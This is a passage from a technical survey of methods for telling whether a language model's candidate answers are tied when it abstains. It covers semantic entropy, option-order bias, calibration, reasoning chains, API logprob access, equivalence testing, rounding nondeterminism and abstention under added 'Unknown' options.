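Token probabilities avoid the sampling noise, but rescaling magnifies any error in them. If the model abstains with probability 0.98, probabilities of 0.012 for A and 0.008 for B become a split of 60 to 40. If the investigator has mistakenly counted a string with a probability of 0.002 under A instead of B, the true split is 50 to 50.

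It is also unclear whether such rare answers show how the model would divide its probability if it had to answer every time. At an abstention mass of 0.98, the split describes only one reply in fifty, and those replies may have an unusual opening, such as "It was" where the model nearly always starts with "I". A conditional split therefore means little unless the abstention mass is reported with it.

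### Grouping replies by meaning

The best-known grouping method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten replies to each question and put two replies in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. Thus "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the implications. They then added up the probabilities in each group $c$ and computed the entropy of the groups:

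$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

The entropy is zero if all replies mean the same thing, and it rises as probability spreads over more meanings. But it is a poor measure of ties. Two answers tied at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, while one answer at 80% and three others at about 6.7% each have an entropy of 0.72, even though the leading answer is twelve times as probable as any other. The group shares used to calculate the entropy are the useful output for identifying a tie.

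Farquhar and colleagues' main method of computing those shares can make tied answers look unequal. It averages the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens instead of adding them, so that long replies don't score low merely for being long. Suppose a one-token answer and a four-token answer each have probability 0.40, and each appears once in the sample. Averaging raises the longer answer's score to $0.40^{1/4}$, or about 0.80, while the shorter answer stays at 0.40, so the tie becomes a split of roughly 33 to 67. Their discrete version counts the replies in each group instead. It needs no token probabilities, did about as well in their tests, and is the better choice here.

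Even the counts depend on the sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If a single token decides between two answers split 92 to 8, the weaker one never appears. Two tied answers would both remain possible, so this setting exaggerates clear leads more than it hides ties.

The tests measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. This is good evidence that grouping removes irrelevant variation in wording, but the tests didn't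 directly check whether each group's share of the probability is accurate. The models tested (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are also now old.

Later results are mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using five samples per question. It explains that models repeat misconceptions consistently, so their replies agree but are wrong. This is a serious weakness when detecting errors but not when testing for ties, because a model's candidate answers aren't tied if it always gives the same wrong one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* also cites work by McCabe and colleagues (2026) showing that the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy. If they do so because small samples miss rare answers, estimates of the gap between the two leading answers should be less affected than estimates of entropy.

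Grouping errors can affect the gap more directly. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that merging different meanings understates uncertainty and that splitting paraphrases overstates it. With two candidates, merging can hide one of them, while splitting can create a false tie. For example, an answer with 60% could become two groups of 30%. In a real example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method put the date and the year in separate groups and classed the model as uncertain. Whether they are separate answers depends on what the asker wanted to know, which is a reason to define the candidates before looking at the counts.

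Abstentions also cause grouping errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Lamb and colleagues in which a language model grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were wordy refusals that the model put in separate groups. Unless these refusals are removed, each may be counted as a candidate answer and assigned a share of the probability. It is safer to remove abstentions before grouping the answers.

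Some newer methods don't group replies. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes one, kernel language entropy, which scores how similar each pair of replies is and so can account for replies that are related but not equivalent. But it produces a single number for overall uncertainty, not separate shares for A and B.

Short answers from a fixed list need much less of this. For questions about dice and coins, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much probability went to unlisted continuations, such as "two" where the list had "2". It was very low in every setting.

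### When the first token disagrees with the reply

Reading the probabilities of the option letters at the start of a reply takes little compute, but the model may go on to write something else. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the full reply for six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed as often as 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, disagreement ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. Some replies opened with "Sure" or another pleasantry, and others were refusals.

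The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. The letters A to D could still be ranked by their first-token probabilities, as any set of probabilities can. Rescaling those four probabilities to sum to 1 would show how the model favors each letter when it does answer, but not that it almost never answers.

The format of the prompt can also shift the first token. When the instructions included an example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instructions simply told it to start with a letter. Its full replies to the example prompt were spread more evenly over the options than its first letters were. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in one Mistral model whose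 first token already matched its text.

These models date from 2023, and the rates had already fallen sharply with size, so current models may do much better. In any case, an investigator can, with little effort, check that some full replies match the first-token reading and report how much probability the listed letters had before rescaling. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports this second figure for two small Qwen3 models. The letters A to D had 78.7% of the next-token probability in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 73.2% in the 1.7-billion one. In a version of the smaller model with random noise added to its weights, the letters had only 4.5%. Rescaling would completely hide the difference between 78.7% and 4.5%.

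An alternative is to read the probabilities at the position where the answer letter appears. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) does this by searching each reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on. This works if the letter follows a neutral opening, but if the model has already reasoned its way to an answer, the letter's probability mostly reflects the text before it.

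### Option letters and option order

The order of the options also changes the split. Khan and colleagues gave the two Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each with its options in eight different orders. The answer changed at least once on 77% of the questions for the smaller model and 55% for the larger.

In one example from Khan and colleagues, the question was what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the correct option was flashlights and extra batteries. With its weights compressed to 4 bits, the smaller model chose whichever option was in position A in all four rotations of the options. But when they averaged each option's probability over the rotations, flashlights came first with 0.38 and the runner-up had 0.24, so the bias toward A had hidden a preference for the correct answer.

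Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested rotation on a much larger scale, with 41 versions of open models and 12 question sets. Answers changed mainly when the two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. In the median case, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap between those two options than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. An answer that changes with the order is therefore some evidence of a near tie, and anyone can check for it without token probabilities. It also means that a gap measured in a single order is least reliable when it is small.

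Averaging over the order of the options can make a lopsided distribution look like a tie. Suppose a model gives 97% to whichever of two options comes first. The average over both orders is 50/50, although neither prompt produced anything like a tie. The average correctly shows that the model has no preference based on content, but it doesn't describe the output distribution behind the abstention, which came from one prompt with one order. The results should therefore report each order separately, along with the average.

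The method of averaging across the two answer orders also matters. Suppose the split based on content alone is 70% for A and 30% for B, and listing an option first multiplies its odds by nine. A then gets 95% when it comes first and 21% when it comes second. The mean is 58%, which shrinks the answer gap from 0.40 to 0.16. Averaging the log odds instead recovers the 70/30 split, provided that position multiplies the odds by a constant.

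Ok and colleagues tested a similar calculation, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the largest product. It cut the number of questions whose answer changed with the order by about a third, partly by settling on a wrong option. Dividing out an estimated preference for each letter barely reduced that number, although it spread the answers more evenly over the letters. Measuring the gap between options also requires taking the square root of each product before rescaling. Otherwise, a split of 70 to 30 in both orders becomes 84 to 16.

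Testing only one order also can't show whether a model favours a letter or a position in the list. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D, which was also the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. Moving the option texts while keeping the letters in place balances out both effects without separating them, which is enough for reading the split. With four options, rotating the texts takes four runs, while testing every possible order takes 24. If "I don't know" is one of the listed options, its position can also change the probability the model gives to abstaining.

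### Temperature scaling and what the probabilities mean

Raw probabilities from chat models tend to be too extreme. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five multiple-choice sets and found that most gave their chosen answer a probability above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. The probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 84% for GPT-4o, though Falcon 7B's were barely better than chance. More accurate models had probabilities that were more useful for this but no better calibrated.

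A common correction is temperature scaling, which Kumaran and colleagues applied to GPT-4o. The investigator fits the temperature $T$ on questions with known answers. For two candidates, the corrected share of A is

$$q'_A = \frac{q_A^{1/T}}{q_A^{1/T} + q_B^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling preserves exact ties and keeps the same answer in the lead, but it can shrink the gap considerably. At GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1, a raw split of 95 to 5 becomes about 67 to 33. If a corrected gap of up to 0.10 counts as a near tie, so does every raw split up to about 69 to 31. The investigator must therefore decide beforehand whether to apply the tolerance to the raw gap or the corrected gap. The raw gap shows which reply the model is likely to give, and the corrected gap shows roughly how much more likely one answer is to be right.

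When an answer has several wordings, the order of combining and scaling also matters. In the New York example, combining the wordings first and then scaling at 4.1 gives 52 to 48, a near tie. Scaling the three strings first and then combining them gives 65 to 35, because scaling brings the probability of each New York wording closer to Boston's. Scaling first can even break an exact tie, turning one string at 0.40 against two wordings at 0.20 each into a split of 37 to 63. Calibration concerns how often an answer is right, so it makes sense to combine the wordings first and fit the temperature on the combined answers.

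When one token decides the answer, counts from samples drawn at a temperature below 1 overstate the leading answer's lead. *The Confidence Manifold* sampled at 0.7, which turns a 70 to 30 split into about 77 to 23.

A fitted temperature may not carry over to other questions, just as Moon's conversion of P(True) did not. Rotating the options can also improve calibration, and it doesn't require known answers. Khan and colleagues found that averaging over four rotations cut the mean difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.33 to 0.09 in the smaller Qwen3 model at 4 bits. Compression had badly damaged that model, so the gain would probably be smaller in an undamaged one.

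Calibration can't fix every mismatch, for example on questions about pure chance. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, roll a die and make eight other random choices, five times each, then repeated the requests with words such as "fair" added. Both models answered heads every time, with a probability above 0.99, and both rolled a 4 every time. Adding "fair" lowered GPT-4.1's probability for its die roll only from 0.96 to 0.92, still far from the one sixth expected of a fair die.

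A model's output distribution can be very lopsided even when the outcomes themselves are equally likely. Asked to call a coin flip, the model has to write one side or the other, and the token probabilities show how likely it is to write each. These may differ from the odds the model would state if asked. If a model strongly favors one answer to a question about chance, its candidate answers aren't tied in the output, but it might still say the outcomes are equally likely.

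When the prompt left out the word "fair", all five of DeepSeek's die rolls were 4, although their returned probabilities averaged only 0.3. At that average, five 4s would happen at most 0.24% of the time. Perhaps the service sampled at a lower temperature than the one used to calculate the probabilities it returned. Whatever the cause, returned probabilities are worth comparing with a count of actual replies.

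### After a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is then an average over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The final token's probability gives only $P(a \mid x, r)$, where $r is the one reasoning chain that was sampled. Suppose half of the chains conclude that the answer is A and half that it is B. The final token mostly repeats its chain's conclusion, so its probability may be 0.99 on every run even though the two answers are tied. Detecting the tie requires sampling the chain in several separate runs.

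Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found strong evidence of this effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not the answer was right. To find out why, they took 3,900 reasoning chains that mentioned the model's eventual answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so much of the apparent certainty came from the answer already being in the text.

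Agreement between separate runs remained a much better guide to errors when models reasoned. On a set of visual mathematics problems, the ranking score for agreement among ten runs was 0.35 for a Qwen3 model that didn't reason and 0.77 for its reasoning counterpart, while the score for the entropy of the answer tokens fell from 0.41 to −0.06. On a task of naming pet breeds, however, reasoning made agreement a worse guide to errors too. That exception matters less for ties, since the split measures agreement between runs, whether or not the answers are right.

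Welch and colleagues tested only models that take images, and their explanation relies partly on unclear pictures. The formula applies equally to text, but the size of the effect may differ. Studies of text-only reasoning have mostly tested whether token probabilities can identify good chains. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) found that confidence averaged over a whole chain separates right chains from wrong ones, though a few very confident tokens can hide many low-confidence ones. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) concludes that much of what such filtering detects, in the chains it studied, is their length, and neither measure compares candidate answer A with B.

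For a reasoning model, the investigator should run the whole process many times and count the final answers. If 20 runs give A nine times, B eight times and an abstention three times, the split between A and B among the runs that gave an answer is 53 to 47, even if the last token had a probability of 0.99 each time. Weighting the runs by that probability adds nothing, because it is about the same for every answer.

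### Which services return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Commercial services return less, and what they return varies by model. Toney-Wails and Wails reported in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If a candidate's token isn't on that list, the investigator knows only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering.

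OpenAI restricts access to token probabilities more for its reasoning models. Plaut and colleagues couldn't test o1 or o3-mini because the service gave no probabilities for them, and a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* describes the same restriction on every reasoning model since o1-preview. Reports on the later GPT-5 models conflict. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one poster quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, and expects the same error across the GPT-5 series. But the developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* received probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, and got an empty list only after requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format. Both accounts could be right if the error occurs only when reasoning is on.

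Official sources don't make clear which models return token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for GPT-5 on Azure shows a sample reply with an empty field for them, but the sample request hadn't asked for any. On Google's developer forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirms that Gemini didn't return them through the interface that imitates OpenAI's, but doesn't cover Google's own interface. Most of this information comes from users' posts about particular models, so a single test request is more reliable than any list.

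*GYROval* (2026) notes that when a service returns only text, reordering the options is the one remedy left for option bias, because the statistical corrections need probabilities. Repeated sampling also still works, but it takes more runs. For reasoning models, the missing probabilities matter little, since the investigator would have to count separate runs anyway.

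## How close two answers must be to count as tied

An even split in a handful of replies is weak evidence of a tie, because a model that favours one answer will often produce an even split by chance. Reading token probabilities avoids this sampling error, but the logits still contain rounding error. To call two answers tied, an investigator has to choose the largest gap that counts as a tie and then show that the measurement rules out a larger one.

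### Failing to find a difference

Suppose a model commits to an answer 20 times, giving A 14 times and B 6 times. A model with a true 50/50 split would produce counts at least this uneven 11.5% of the time. This is well above the usual 5% cut-off, so the standard significance test finds no significant difference, even though A came up more than twice as often. With five answers, no result can reach significance, because even the most uneven result, the same answer all five times, would occur 6.25% of the time if the answers were tied. If the true split is 60 to 40, the test on 20 answers fails to detect the difference about 87% of the time.

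Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call reading a non-significant result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. The difference may be negligible, or the data may be too few or too variable to reveal it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that count a replication as successful when neither the original study nor the repeat finds a significant effect, since studies with small enough samples will nearly always meet that standard. Likewise, an investigator who treats every non-significant difference between answers as a tie will find many ties if they sample very few replies.

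An even count is only weak evidence of a tie. A tied model gives 10 A's and 10 B's in 20 answers 17.6% of the time, and a model with a 60/40 split does so 11.7% of the time, so the result favours a tie by a factor of only 1.5.

### Testing for a near tie

In equivalence testing, the investigator starts by assuming that the gap is too large to count as a near tie and looks for data that rule this out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. For answers A and B, the first tests the hypothesis that A leads by at least the tolerance, and the second tests the hypothesis that B does. If the investigator can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the answers are a near tie.

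The same test is easier to run with an interval. If A appears $n_A$ times and B appears $n_B$ times in $n$ independent answers, the estimated gap, negative when B leads, and its approximate 90% interval are

$$\hat g = \frac{n_A-n_B}{n}, \qquad \hat g \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat g^2}{n}}$$

For two answers to count as tied, the whole interval must lie between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance. It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error. For the 10–10 result, it runs from −0.37 to +0.37, so the data are compatible with splits as uneven as 68 to 32 in either direction.

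The table shows how many answers are needed to find a near-tie. The third column gives the number needed if the observed gap is zero. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a near-tie when the two answers really are tied.

| Tolerance | Most uneven split that counts as a near tie | Minimum answers, if the observed gap is zero | Answers for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
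| 0.05 | 52.5 / 47.5 | 1,083 | about 3,430 |
| 0.10 | 55 / 45 | 271 | about 860 |
| 0.20 | 60 / 40 | 68 | about 215 |
| 0.30 | 65 / 35 | 31 | about 96 |

The last column follows from Lakens's sample sizes. If A scores +1 and B scores −1, the scores of a nearly tied model have a standard deviation of about 1, so a tolerance of 0.10 is a tenth of a standard deviation. For that tolerance, Lakens gives 1,713 observations per group when comparing two groups. A single series of answers needs half as many, or about 860, which is large enough to allow for chance variation in the counts. With 860 answers, a split of 448 to 412 still passes the test, but 449 to 411 fails.

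These sample sizes assume an exact tie. If the true gap is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.10, a test with 860 answers succeeds only a little over 40% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 2,470 answers. The sizes also count only runs that produce an answer, so testing a model that abstains 91% of the time takes about 9,500 runs to get 860 answers.

The answers must also be independent. Twenty answers listed in one reply aren't independent, because the earlier ones influence the later ones. Repeating the question 20 times under greedy decoding doesn't work either, because the answers should all be the same.

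A large sample can show both that a difference exists and that it is small. If a model gives A 5,200 times and B 4,800 times, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.06. A leads, but the two answers are a near tie at a tolerance of 0.10. Lakens points out that statistics can't support the claim that an effect is exactly zero, so no sample can establish an exact tie.

### Choosing the tolerance

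The investigator must set the tolerance before looking at the counts. Otherwise, they could see a 10–10 result, set the tolerance to 0.40 and declare a near tie. Tomek and colleagues offer no universal rule for choosing such bounds, but suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. They mention that drug regulators treat two products as equivalent when the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For the probabilities of two answers, a ratio of 1.25 is a split of about 56 to 44, or a gap of 0.11. This limit was chosen for drugs and need not suit language models, but it suggests that 0.10 is not unusually strict.

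When theory gives no guidance, Lakens proposes setting the bound at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This would be a poor way to define a tie. With 100 answers, the tolerance would be about 0.29, so a model that gives one answer 64% of the time would count as undecided.

A fixed tolerance can also mislead when there are many candidate answers. If A has 15% of the conditional split, B has 5% and the rest is spread thinly, the gap is only 0.10, although A is three times as probable as B. It makes sense to require that the top two answers hold most of the split, or to apply the tolerance to their shares of their combined probability, which here are 75% and 25%, a gap of 0.50. With many candidates, it is also safer to pick the top two from one batch of replies and measure the gap in a fresh batch, because using the same counts for both can distort the estimate.

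For small samples, a Bayesian calculation at least shows how strongly the evidence supports a near tie. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, includes credible intervals and Bayes factors among the alternatives to equivalence tests. If every split between two answers is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a gap within 0.10 is 10%. A 10–10 result raises it to about 36%, so a near tie is still less likely than not. The figure also depends on the starting assumption, which the investigator should report with it.

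### Other wordings of the question

Drawing more samples from one prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it doesn't show how the answers would split under other wordings of the question. Moon's paraphrases of a single scoring rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%, and the split between answers could vary with wording too. Sampling the exact prompt is the right way to explain one particular abstention, but the broader claim that a model is undecided between A and B requires testing several wordings.

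Suppose that the true gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. With $k$ wordings and $n$ answers in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the average gap near a tie is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Drawing more answers from the same prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_w$ is 0.20. With 860 answers from one wording, the interval for that wording's gap is about ±0.06. With 86 answers from each of ten wordings, the interval for the average gap is about ±0.13, which is too wide for a tolerance of 0.10. The second interval is wider because it includes variation between wordings, which the first leaves out.

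Felicio (2026) applies the same principle to a different problem in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of models, but Felicio treats each of the 54 pairings of a model and a body of text as one independent unit, because copies within a pairing share so much.

Averaging over wordings, like averaging over option orders, can make two answers look tied when they aren't tied under any single wording, so the results should also include the gap for each wording.

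### Ties created by rounding

Reading the logits directly avoids sampling error, but rounding can create exact ties. Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing doubles at each power of two. Felicio reports that logits in this format are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and that the top two tokens have exactly equal logits at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, with a median of 1.16%.

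If the format rounds to the nearest grid point, two logits recorded as equal could have differed by up to one step before rounding. The table shows how a difference of that size splits probability between the two tokens.

| Size of the logits | Grid step | Most uneven split that can appear as an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 51.6 / 48.4 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 53.1 / 46.9 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 56.2 / 43.8 |

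At a rounding step of 0.125, the hidden gap is at most about 0.06, so a recorded tie is still a near tie at a tolerance of 0.10. At a step of 0.25, the hidden gap can reach 0.12, so a recorded tie may not be a near tie. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, because two almost identical logits on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full step apart.

Computing the model's output head in the 32-bit format fp32 removes nearly all exact ties caused by rounding. The output head is the last stage of the model, which multiplies the final internal state by a large matrix to give one logit per token. Fp32 has 23 fractional bits, so for logits between 16 and 32, the spacing between representable values falls from 0.125 to about 0.000002. Felicio used an fp32 output head for every analysis of the gaps between leading tokens. The model has to recompute the logits this way, because converting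 the recorded ones to fp32 only stores the same rounded numbers with more digits.

An fp32 head can't undo rounding in the earlier layers. If one token leads by 0.001 in its output, the two tokens are very close, but rounding may determine which one leads.

### Why greedy replies change

The earlier layers matter because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the result up to about 1.008, the next number bfloat16 can represent after 1.0. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, the result stays at 1.0.

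Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Across these combinations, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in fp32.

In one of their examples, two replies diverge at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The first pair implies a logit difference of 0.125, exactly one grid step, and the second is a recorded tie, so a change of one step was enough to switch the token.

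*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes part of the usual explanation, Yuan and colleagues' claim that the order of addition varies because of how parallel threads are scheduled. It says the calculations in a normal run of a model give identical results when repeated on identical batches. On its account, replies vary because a busy server groups more requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The lab's own test supports this. The lab sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. With software that keeps the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

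In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared, token by token, the top choice of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the top token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in fp16, and never in fp32. Both bfloat16 and fp16 are 16-bit formats, but fp16 has three more fractional bits. When they repeated the run with the same batch size, the top token never changed.

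### What a changed token shows

A change in the greedy token is good evidence that the two leading tokens were close. Felicio proves that whenever the top token changes, its original lead over the runner-up was at most twice the total variation between the old and new token probabilities. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If rounding moves 2% of the probability, for example, the top token can change only if its lead was 4 percentage points or less.

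*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the replies of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to 100 school mathematics problems in bfloat16 and fp16. The replies differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens had exactly equal logits at the point Du and colleagues examined. The median logit gap in comparable replies that stayed the same was about 5.9.

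A changed token doesn't always mean a near tie at a tolerance of 0.10. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a fine-tuned model on school mathematics in bfloat16, the median logit gap between the two tokens at a change was 0.125, but the largest was 0.5, which is a split of about 62 to 38.

The absence of a change is much weaker evidence of a clear lead. In an earlier fp16 test by the same researchers, every change occurred where the logit gap was below 0.05, but fewer than one in twenty steps with such a small gap changed. The effect of batch size also depended on the length of the text. At 512 tokens, changing the batch size did not alter any of the gaps. At 384 tokens, it altered more than half of them in batches of 8 or 16, but none in a batch of 32. An investigator could therefore run the same prompt many times and get identical replies only because the gaps never varied, which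 would not show whether the answers were nearly tied.

The counts of greedy replies also don't estimate the probability split. In the Feynman test, the replies were identical for 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". These counts measure only how often each token ranked first under the server's conditions, so the model didn't necessarily give the first continuation a probability of 99.2%.

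The same example shows that a gap between tokens can differ from a gap between answers. Queens is part of New York City, so the two continuations barely differ on where Feynman was born. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" and "have" aren't candidate answers at all. To find out whether a change of token matters, the investigator has to follow both continuations and check whether they give different answers.

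Changing the format often changes a model's text without changing whether its answer is correct. On a set of programming tasks, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but its two programs had the same test result, pass or fail, 97.6% of the time. On school mathematics, however, changing the format changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of problems. A single changed token early in a chain of reasoning can change the rest of the chain. But a near tie at that token doesn't show that the final answers are nearly tied, because many other chains may lead to one of those answers.

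Du and colleagues also tested an fp32 output head as a remedy, using it only when the logit gap was below 0.001. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more prompts, because errors from the earlier layers dominated. For an investigator with a small model, running the whole calculation in fp32 is safer, though Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

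A rounding tie between two answers doesn't itself make a model abstain. Greedy decoding still emits a token, because the software breaks ties between equal logits by some rule, such as taking the token with the lower index. If "Boston" and "New York" are tied at the top, the reply begins with one of them. Rounding can change whether the model abstains only if the commit-abstain margin is close to zero. The same prompt may then get an answer on a quiet server and an abstention on a busy one, but we can't infer the gap between Boston and New York from that change.

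## Asking again with the option to abstain removed or changed

When a model usually abstains, collecting enough answers to test for a near tie can take thousands of runs. Forced choice is much quicker because it removes the option to abstain, so every run should produce an answer. But this also changes the prompt, so the resulting split between answers may not match the split when the model originally abstained.

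The investigator can also rerun the question with the option to abstain changed rather than removed, for example by rewording "Unknown" as "I don't know", moving it up the list of options or replacing it with an unrelated word. If a small change like this makes the abstentions disappear, the prompt was at least partly causing them. This rerun tests why the model abstains, whereas forced choice shows which answer leads when abstaining isn't possible. Both are easiest to interpret in a fresh conversation with one change at a time.

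### Adding "Unknown" to questions that have an answer

Ling and colleagues ran both tests on two sets of logic problems, in which a model reads some facts and judges whether a conclusion is true or false. FLD has synthetic problems that take up to 20 steps to prove, and FOLIO has problems that people wrote in ordinary language. The researchers gave three commercial models 500 problems from each set, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, both with and without a third option ("Unknown" for FLD and "Uncertain" for FOLIO).

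| Model | Problems | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option | Abstention with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

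On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the logic problems and lost 19.8 points of accuracy. Adding "Unknown" to four sets of four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and abstention on those never rose above 7.4%. The lettered format doesn't explain the difference, because relabelling the logic options as A, B and C left abstention almost unchanged.

A likelier explanation is that "Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer to a logic problem, and a model that fails to find a long proof can easily conclude that there isn't one. Both sets also contain problems whose facts don't settle the question, and on 300 of those from each set the models correctly chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time.

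In one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano had to judge whether someone called Kendra was "presidential". Without "Unknown" as a third option, it linked five facts into a proof and answered "True". With that option, it noted that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps and answered "Unknown", even though the step followed from the other facts. The reply counts as an abstention in the results, but it could at least as naturally be called a wrong conclusion from the facts.

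Ling and colleagues instead argue that the mere presence of an extra option triggers abstention, and that training has taught models to imitate the surface form of abstaining. Part of their evidence is that when they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose these words almost as often, within 6.2 percentage points. One reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

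However, the prompts still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" ("uncertain" in the FOLIO version), so the random word was the only label left for a third category that the instructions had already named. The result shows that the label hardly matters. Showing that any extra option would have the same effect would also require removing the third category from the instructions.

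Other small changes also had little effect. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" worked about as well as "Unknown", and moving the option to first or second place changed abstention by at most 4.1 points. These models were much less sensitive to these changes than Moon's were to a line about the form of the reply. Difficulty mattered more, and abstention rose with the number of proof steps, although it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

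The abstentions were also concentrated on particular problems. When Ling and colleagues repeated each abstained problem three more times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. If every problem had been equally likely to draw an abstention, the figure would have been about 8%.

The exact rates may not hold for the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted on a partner company's hardware, and they warn that these performed very differently from the public ones.

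### What forced accuracy implies about ties

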